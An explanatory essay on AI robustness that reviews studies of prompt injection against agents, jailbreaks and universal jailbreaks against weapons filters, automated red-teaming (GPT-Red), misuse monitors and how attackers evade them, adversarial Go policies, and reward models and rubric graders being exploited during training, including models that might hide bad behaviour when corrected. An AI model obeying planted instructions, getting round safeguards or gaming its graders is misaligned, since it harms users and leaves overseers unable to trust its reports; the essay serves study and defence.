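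More capable models were slightly less vulnerable, with a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA score and attack success, but 13 models are too few to rule out chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, the smallest model, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

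They also took a selection of attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other competing model between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Opus therefore seems to resist the attacks that work on weaker models, but the few that do work on it exploit weaknesses that most models share.

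### How capability can help the attacker

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer jobs, such as repairing software or setting up a server, with malicious instructions planted in the files and outputs that the agent would read. Across 26,220 undefended runs, the average attack success rate was 19.6%. The correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was −0.28, again a weak sign that more capable models are more robust. That comparison appears to leave out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the study.

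Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out along with the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so many users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

An injection succeeds only if the model obeys it and can carry it out. Suppose a weak model obeys half of all injections but can complete only 40% of the harmful tasks, so 20% of attacks succeed. If a stronger model obeys a quarter of injections but can complete 95% of the tasks, about 24% of attacks succeed, which makes it slightly more dangerous to use even though it obeys injections half as often.

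Size predicted robustness no more reliably than capability did. The larger model did better in the Llama and Gemma families, but among Qwen models the attack success rate rose from 10.4% at 4 billion parameters to 25.7% at 32 billion. The smallest Qwen model was also from a newer generation, so better training may explain its result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so that rate is not evidence of robustness.

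On a set of especially effective attacks, adding explicit warnings about planted instructions reduced the average success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%, without changing the models or their capabilities.

### Model size, training and the attacker's budget

Commercial models differ in many aspects of their training as well as in size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) isolated it by training models of many sizes in the same way. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and each learned simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam. The attacker could add a short piece of text to an input. The team counted only inputs that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a larger model could not look more robust just by making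 fewer ordinary mistakes.

Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

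Even where increasing model size helps, it is an expensive defence. Adam Gleave, a co-author, described earlier results from the project in a talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024). On spam, attack success fell from around 90% to 10% as model size increased a thousandfold.

Adversarial training achieved similar reductions with far less computing power. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. In one comparison on spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of the computing power used for the original training cut success from 50% to under 10% against an attack of the same relative strength. Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas accuracy on unattacked photographs usually falls after adversarial training.

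Larger models benefited more from this training in some ways. They needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power overall, because each example took more to process. They were also more robust when the attacker put the added text near the end of the input instead of at the very end, where it had been in training. But no model was reliably protected when the added text came at the beginning.

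Attackers can also spend more. Let D be the computing power a developer spends on adversarial training, and A the amount an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. The results roughly follow

A = c·Dˢ

with s below 1 at every size tested. If s were 0.5, doubling the training would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%, and the developer would have to quadruple it to double them. An attacker whose budget grows as fast as the developer's will therefore succeed more often over time. Gleave had been more hopeful about this in 2024, when he said that doubling the training would double the attacker's costs.

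The constant c was larger for bigger models, which favours the developer. Howe and colleagues expect that if this trend continues, attacking sufficiently large, adversarially trained models will eventually take more compute than defending them. Gleave objects that bigger models are also more valuable to attack, so the balance may not change much. Either way, the advantage depends on somebody doing the adversarial training.

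### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go makes it possible to test the robustness of a system that is already superhuman at its task. Language models still make many ordinary mistakes, so a defender of scaling could say that they are not yet capable enough to be robust. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, played far better than any human when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

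An adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo playing at a superhuman setting, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The adversary trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It won even though Go should favour the defender, since attackers can make only legal moves and KataGo had trained entirely on games against an opponent.

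Amateurs could easily beat the adversary, even though it beat KataGo and KataGo beat professionals. The adversary won by leading KataGo to misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones and then capturing them. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the method also worked on other superhuman programs.

KataGo chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and it generally plays better when it examines more of them. Increasing the number from 4,096 to 10 million lowered the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. The extra strength helped, but KataGo, though far stronger than any human player, still lost most of its games to a program that an amateur could beat.

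Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested several defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each. For one defence, KataGo's developer had added positions from the original attack to its training. For another, the team put KataGo through nine rounds in which adversary and defender took turns improving.

| Version of KataGo | Search per move | Games won by the strongest adversary reported |
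|---|---|---|
| Original, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences worked well against known attacks, and the December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But new adversaries found variations, often with much less computing power than the defence had used. The 81% result took less than 5% of the defence's computing power. Most of the variations still involved ring-shaped groups, and people find all of the variations about equally easy to handle. The team also built a professional-level program with a transformer, a different kind of neural network, and the same kind of attack beat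 it too.

This is strong evidence against the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system will stop making silly mistakes. One reply is that KataGo's intelligence is narrow. It can't notice that it keeps losing in the same way, ask for advice or change its play between games, and a more general system might do all three. But attackers also have many more options against a general system than the legal moves on a Go board.

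### Problems that better models solve

More capable models usually handle unusual inputs better, such as hard photographs or awkwardly worded questions, when nobody has chosen those inputs to defeat them. A safety researcher who works on such inputs is probably doing something that capabilities research would soon achieve anyway. Progress is uneven even on these inputs. The AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues studied became much more accurate over two years, but their consistency improved much less.

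Developers have to work specifically on making models resist attackers who can search for new weaknesses. KataGo was still vulnerable to such attackers after it became superhuman at Go, and larger Pythia models were not reliably more resistant than smaller ones. Greater capability does make some of this work more productive, since larger models learn more from each adversarial example in training.

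Jailbreaks and prompt injection are harder to classify, because nearly all the models in these comparisons had some safety training. The weak positive links between capability and robustness in the newer studies may come from capability itself, from the safety training, or from larger models learning more from that training. These results give little reason to think developers could drop safety training and rely on capability alone.

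How quickly robustness improves with capability matters, as well as whether it improves. Gleave asks whether the first models able to cause serious large-scale harm will still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. A rank correlation can't be used to answer that, because it depends only on the order of the models and not on how robust each one is. If four models of increasing capability resist 10%, 11%, 12% and 13% of attacks, the correlation is 100%, even though the most robust model still fails against 87% of attacks.

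## Robust safeguards and robust task performance

A classifier that mistakes an altered photograph of a cat for a truck has failed at its task. A chatbot that answers a disguised request for weapons help may do so clearly, correctly and in detail, even though its developer prohibited it from answering. Researchers call both failures of robustness, but a remedy for one may not help with the other.

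Robust task performance means that a system stays competent when its inputs are hard, unusual, or altered by an attacker. A robust safeguard is a restriction that still works when someone tries to get around it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a more capable version of the system. A classifier that understood images better would stop confusing cats with trucks, but a chatbot that knew more chemistry would give a more dangerous answer if its safeguards failed. A model that knows no chemistry can't help anyone build a chemical weapon, even if its safeguards are weak.

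Task performance and safeguards also need separate scores. A chatbot that refuses every request would score 100% on safeguards and 0% on task performance. One that answers every request would get the reverse, so both would average 50%.

### Capabilities that generalise and goals that generalise

In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) made a related distinction between two ways a model can fail in situations unlike its training. Its capabilities may fail to generalise, so that it breaks down, or they may generalise while its objective does not, so that it competently pursues something its developers did not want.

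Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot to fetch red boxes, which are always on the left-hand shelf during training. In a new warehouse, they are on the right. The robot might crash into the unfamiliar shelving because its capabilities fail to generalise. Or it might steer around every obstacle but deliver the wrong boxes, because it has learned to fetch whatever is on the left. In the second case, better steering would let it deliver the wrong boxes faster without correcting the error.

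Researchers now usually call this second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used an older name, objective robustness failure, and presented what it described as the first explicit demonstrations of it in agents that learn from rewards. Mikulik considers it the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder people's attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better. People might prefer that some systems become totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong goal.

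A jailbroken chatbot is like the robot that fetches the wrong boxes, because both still have their abilities but use them for the wrong purpose. However, the chatbot's purpose came from an attacker, while the robot learned its goal in training. The restriction that failed may also have been in a separate filter, which has no goals. A perfect filter for weapons questions would not correct the robot's goal, and a robot with exactly the right goal might still obey a forged order.

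Mikulik concedes that nobody has an obvious way to measure the two kinds of generalisation separately, and the comments on *2-D Robustness* show the difficulty. One commenter called an image classifier's mistake about a panda a pure failure of capability. Another asked why it wasn't a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately". A third replied that people can describe almost any failure either way, but that experiments often settle the matter. If slightly retraining a model or rewording its prompt produces the right behaviour, the model probably already had the ability.

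### A weapons filter, a medical model and a web agent

A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with weapons is a safeguard, even though recognising disguised requests requires considerable capability. Improving the filter raises its own task performance, but doesn't let the chatbot do anything new for its users. Whether an improvement counts as a better safeguard or better task performance therefore depends on the whole system, not only on the part that changed.

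When a medical model misses tumours on a rare kind of scan, the problem is task performance, though the harm can be fatal. Nobody is trying to get round a restriction, and a more capable model would probably miss fewer tumours.

An agent that reads web pages needs both kinds of robustness. Suppose a user asks it to book a hotel, and one of the pages it reads contains planted text telling it to send the user's card number to a stranger. There are four possible outcomes:

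| | Books the hotel | Does not book the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the planted text** | The user gets what they wanted | The card is safe, but the agent was no help |
| **Obeys the planted text** | The user gets a room and may not notice the theft | The agent fails at everything |

An agent often has to ignore an attacker's planted text to finish the user's task, because the text would otherwise divert it. But an agent can also do what both the user and the attacker want, as GPT-5 often did in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. A test of such agents therefore has to check whether the agent followed the planted text and whether it finished the user's task.

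OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which a coding agent must finish a job without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models in the GPT-5.6 family, left the changes alone in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5, but each model both left them alone and did the job correctly in 44% of cases.

### Filters that block weapons help

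*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters Anthropic has built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example conversations of both kinds. The developers translate, reword and disguise these examples, and use them to train two classifiers.

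One classifier checks the user's message. The other estimates, after each word or word fragment of the chatbot's answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. To cover a new danger, developers can edit the list and retrain.

The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in some field. Sharma and colleagues reason that making a weapon takes many steps and that novices can't check the advice they receive. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent and the attacker can't try again, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would raise that chance to nearly 100%.

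The team offered prizes of up to $15,000 to people who could break a prototype. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. None of them reported an attack that got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a usable product.

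An updated version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without the classifiers, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations the team sampled. It needed 23.7% more computing power to run. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, which did not have these low overheads. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on people who ask them. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a contest with prizes for breaking the system had produced one universal jailbreak.

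Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the overhead further in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system first runs a very simple classifier on internal signals that Claude already computes while writing, so this check adds almost no computation. The simple classifier passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger one, which judges each answer together with the question. The table compares this system with the previous generation and two intermediate designs. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

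| System | Computing cost of the filter (previous generation = 100) | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

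If the previous generation added about 24% to the cost of running Claude, the final system would add less than 1%. The refusal rate fell less than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 suggests, because the previous-generation system refused only 0.073% in their own tests.

The evidence for greater robustness is also thin for the final system on its own. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They also found none in the two-classifier design that preceded it, but experts outside the contest did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

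This work has improved a safeguard without making Claude better at any task, apart from answering some harmless questions that an earlier filter would have blocked. General capability still contributes to better safeguards. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones resisted attacks better, so advances in language models can improve the filters while also making the chatbots they guard more dangerous.

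### Training agents against an automated attacker

Prompt injection requires a different approach, because a developer can't protect an agent's user just by blocking a topic. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026), OpenAI described a model it had trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI built most of the training exercises from tasks it already used to improve its models' capabilities, such as searching the web, handling email and writing software.

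In a typical exercise, a defending model begins one of these tasks. The program pauses it and lets GPT-Red alter one thing the defender is about to read, such as a search result or the body of an email, before the defender continues. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack follows the rules and the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so it can't do well by refusing to work.

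GPT-Red and the defenders both keep learning, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as old ones stop working. In a controlled experiment with smaller models, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent main models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run anyone has documented.

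OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the resulting attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a replica of the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. The attacker also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI keeps it separate from the models it releases because it would also help criminals find weaknesses.

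OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on the test:

- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in a user's message.
- When GPT-Red could repeatedly probe GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded.
- On harder attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task that the team had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test and 89% in the best one.

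A company could truthfully advertise the first number while its customers faced something closer to the third. In another set of tests with attacks hidden in search results and tool outputs, OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper and less capable model, scored 94.6%, so general ability doesn't explain all of the improvement.

It is unclear whether the model became robust by doing less. OpenAI acknowledges that a less capable model is naturally harder to attack and says this is not useful robustness. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for refusals of legitimate requests, but it gives no figures for either. The defenders' reward makes it plausible that normal capabilities were unaffected. A clean test would be to train a second copy of the model on the same tasks without any attacks, then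 compare the two copies on ordinary work. The second copy is needed because the exercises are also practice at useful tasks, so any gain in capability could come from that practice instead of the attacks.

Figures for GPT-5.6 as a whole look different where a safeguard has to refuse the user. Its resistance to jailbreaks was about the same as GPT-5.5's, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks. The system card gives these results for biology questions, with only the model's own training to protect it:

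| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to requests with severe risks | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe responses to requests with both good and bad uses | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless requests that the model did not wrongly refuse | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.6 became much more willing to answer harmless questions and slightly worse at withholding dangerous answers. Filters and refusals have to separate well-meaning users from malicious ones, who may ask nearly the same thing. Resisting prompt injection involves less of a conflict, because obeying planted instructions would rarely help the user. This makes prompt injection the easiest place to improve safeguards and task performance together, and gives companies a strong commercial reason to do so.

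### The argument from catastrophic misuse

Aidan O'Gara has argued that adversarial robustness should count as useful safety research because it could prevent people from using AI to cause a catastrophe. The argument has four main steps:

1. Future models could help people do enormous harm, most plausibly by making biological weapons.
2. Models do not reliably refuse to help. O'Gara cited attacks that worked on GPT-4 in 46.9% of attempts and on Claude 2 in 2.1%.
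3. The problem will not go away easily, since researchers have published thousands of papers on it and attackers have broken most of the proposed defences.
4. Progress is still possible, and even an imperfect defence would stop attackers with limited skill or resources.

O'Gara assumes that the most dangerous models will be closed ones that outsiders can use but not download. Robust refusals would offer little protection in an open model, because anyone with its weights can retrain it to drop them.

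Ryan Greenblatt agreed with almost all of this in the comments but thought other measures would be easier. He expanded his reply in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024). A company could remove dangerous biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to users whose identity it had checked. Several automated monitors would score each request to that model, and people would review the most suspicious ones. The company could then ban offenders or report them to the police.

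These monitors would not need to be very reliable if a weapon took many requests to develop. Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests, and the monitors catch each one with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The calculation assumes that each request carries an independent chance of detection. If a jailbreak that fools the monitors once fools them every time, an average detection rate of 5% could mean that the company catches 5% of attackers immediately and never catches the other 95%. Greenblatt's plan is meant to avoid this by hiding from attackers which requests the monitors have flagged, so that they can't refine a method through trial and error.

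The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 independent attackers each have a 0.6% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Greenblatt proposed that a company with more than three open investigations should close the biology model or pay for much more human review.

O'Gara answered that the plan still relies on automated monitors, which attackers can fool, and that robustness would make the plan cheaper. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 requests, and a person earning $5 an hour spends 15 seconds checking each one. The checks would cost $6.25 a month. A filter that exempted 99% of requests from human review would reduce that to about six cents, but it would be safe only if attackers couldn't get their requests exempted. Greenblatt agreed that more robustness would help considerably, and disputed only whether companies needed more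 than they already had.

The plan is weakest when an attacker needs only a few answers. If an attacker needs five requests instead of 100, the same monitors catch the attacker only 23% of the time. A commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* agreed that layers of ordinary protection were the best near-term approach, but asked what would happen once models surpassed human experts in dangerous fields. Greenblatt notes in the post that the plan does nothing about open models.

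### What companies do now

By 2026 OpenAI was using most of the measures that O'Gara and Greenblatt had discussed. It trains GPT-5.6 to refuse dangerous requests, runs automated monitors on the model's conversations, investigates suspicious accounts, and gives vetted biologists and security researchers wider access. On deliberately difficult test cases, the monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content, far more than the 5% in Greenblatt's example.

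Yet the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. A monitor can therefore have a high average detection rate and still miss nearly everything from an attacker who has found the right method, which supports O'Gara's concern. But the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and immediately see what it flagged. Greenblatt's plan depends on denying attackers that kind of help, so the result is weaker evidence about criminals who have to guess and may lose their accounts.

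A jailbreak is also more dangerous when the model keeps more of its ability. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so an attacker who got past the filter would have received much worse advice. OpenAI's automated search, which used over 700,000 hours of processor time, found a jailbreak that reduced the model's performance almost not at all. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the model initially solved 10% of the tasks under the jailbreak, and it solved none after further repairs.

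Stronger safeguards have also caused trouble for legitimate users. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity protections for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, but create some friction for harmless users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were frequently refusing requests from many people who defend computer systems. In August OpenAI responded with two levels of special access. One gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity restrictions, and the other gives them a specialised model for more advanced work. At the first level, the model's abilities are unchanged, and OpenAI relies on knowing who the defenders are to prevent misuse.

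## Whether alignment methods need robust helper models

Criminals and paid testers deliberately look for weaknesses in a chatbot's safeguards, but ordinary training can also find weaknesses in a model without anyone intending an attack. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, such as a confident falsehood, the language model will give that kind of answer more often.

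A reward model is one kind of helper model, a model that developers use to train, check or supervise another. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that exploitable helpers could cause many plans for aligning advanced AI to fail. Its argument has four premises:

1. Developers will rely on helpers to train and check a more powerful main model.
2. Those helpers will have exploitable weaknesses, as machine learning systems have had so far.
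3. Training will push the main model towards outputs that exploit those weaknesses.
4. The resulting main model will be misaligned, which will be dangerous if it is powerful enough.

### Which methods are most exposed

The third premise applies to some methods more than others. FAR.AI gave these subjective ratings:

| Method | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
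|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they struggle to check | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model consults copies of itself on hard questions and a new model learns to imitate the result | High | Low | Medium |
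| Auditing tools, which test or inspect the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A model has a strong incentive to exploit the helper's errors when the helper's score is the training reward. Imitation learning avoids this problem, but it limits the model to roughly human performance. An auditing tool gives no reward, though some of the pressure to exploit errors returns if developers adjust the training after each failed audit and try again.

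FAR.AI worries less about weaknesses in the main model. A well-aligned model that attackers can sometimes fool is not necessarily dangerous, and a very capable one might fix its own weaknesses. Developers can also keep outsiders away during training, if necessary by disconnecting the computers from the internet. But they can't isolate the main model from the reward model, which has to score its outputs. Errors in those scores can also give the main model the wrong goals. FAR.AI's secondary concern is that an aligned but exploitable main model might be unable to restrain hostile people or other AI systems.

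### The forecast and the preferred remedy

The authors count robustness as solved when nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remain. In March 2023 they gave a 20% chance that this would happen before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to transform the economy and society), 45% that it would happen afterwards, and 35% that it would never happen. Their estimates therefore give an 80% chance that developers will have to use exploitable helper models to align the first transformative AI.

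The 45% reflects the money and automated research that transformative AI would bring to the problem. Cryptography is a hopeful precedent because codebreakers defeated new ciphers for decades before designers produced some that withstood attack. The 35% reflects the possibility that attacks will keep improving as fast as defences. All three numbers are guesses, and the authors expected people who think transformative AI is far away to be more optimistic about solving robustness before it arrives.

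FAR.AI prefers research on fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some helpers fail, even though the argument makes robustness look essential. It considers this research neglected and plausibly tractable, whereas many researchers have worked on robustness with only modest progress. The approach resembles limiting what a compromised computer program can do instead of trying to remove every bug. For example, developers could stop the main model from querying its auditing tools, or use several unrelated kinds of helper. As with the misuse monitors described earlier, extra helpers add little protection if the same trick works on all of them.

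### How a better score can mean a worse answer

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A noisy scorer adds a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, to each answer's true quality. An exploitable scorer is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000, but gives the remaining one an unbeatable score because it contains a trick, even though its true quality is only average.

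With the exploitable scorer, the expected quality of the chosen answer is

0.999ⁿ · m(n)

where m(n) is the average quality of the best of n ordinary answers. The results are:

| Answers generated (n) | True quality, noisy scorer | Chance that the exploitable scorer picks a trick | True quality, exploitable scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 2.27 |
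| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

With the noisy scorer, selection improves quality less, but quality keeps rising as the number of answers grows. With the exploitable scorer, quality peaks at a little over 100 answers and then falls until choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. If the answers that exploit the scorer were worse than average, choosing by score would become worse than choosing at random. A tester who checked 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of finding no error in this scorer, so a test of average accuracy would probably miss the problem.

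### Measurements with real models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall with language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, optimised a language model against each smaller model, and tracked the larger model's score, called the gold score.

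They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions at up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a lower β, which the team interprets as greater robustness.

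Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make overoptimisation worse. This is mild evidence that a stronger main model will not automatically overwhelm its helper, but the team compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a judge.

Newer AI graders have similar weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with an AI grader marking each answer against a list of criteria. As training went on, they counted how often a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected the credit that the grader had just begun to give for a criterion.

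With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A common mistake was to credit an answer for meeting a two-part requirement when it met only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% without rising, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end.

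A more capable grader therefore removed much of the problem. However, judges who did not use the criteria still preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger grader. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The criteria were at fault, so even a perfectly robust grader would have rewarded these answers.

### The objection that feedback repairs the errors

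Both experiments kept the helper fixed during training, but developers can update a reward model as they go. Ryan Greenblatt, who later argued that companies could manage misuse without robust models, made this objection in the comments on FAR.AI's post. If the main model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, people will see some of them and rate them lower, and the updated reward model will stop overrating them. The reward model may still have other weaknesses, but it only has to be accurate enough about the answers the main model currently produces.

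On this view, poor robustness amounts to poor sample efficiency, so developers need more human judgments to get the same improvement. Greenblatt thinks sample efficiency improves as models get larger and that companies have strong reasons to improve it further. Anyone who still considers sample efficiency a bottleneck could work on it directly. He extends the argument to debate and other oversight schemes. He also disputes the fourth premise, because he expects a model that learns to please a faulty reward model to be less useful rather than dangerous. He still sees other important reasons to improve robustness.

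Adam Gleave of FAR.AI largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF with regular updates, but thought the difference in sample efficiency could be enormous. Suppose answers can mislead in any combination of 20 ways, such as false confidence or invented references. A reward model that generalises well might need 20 corrections, one for each way, while one that had to be corrected on every combination would need more than a million.

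Gleave also doubted that people could correct a model fast enough when developers train it to do something it has never seen people do well. People may be unable to correct it on tasks too complex for them to judge. And a model that has earned rewards for bad behaviour might respond to correction by hiding the behaviour better, though Gleave later said this worry was not central to his view.

Greenblatt suggested that direct preference optimisation, which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model, would remove the problem for ordinary RLHF. Gleave suspected it would only make the problem less visible. Later evidence favours Gleave's view. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, following much the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning.

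### How well repair works

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of fresh feedback from their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d). If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final score rises by

βd · ln k

If the total distance is fixed, going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. But if developers go as far in every round as they did in the first, the same assumptions imply that the total gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds. That would strongly support Greenblatt, provided each new reward model scored the new answers as accurately as the first one scored the old answers.

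Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, put a 410-million-parameter model through four rounds of RLHF, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds helped a lot. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the main model from its original version each round worked reliably, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

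Needing more comparisons could be very expensive. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain in true quality grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons.

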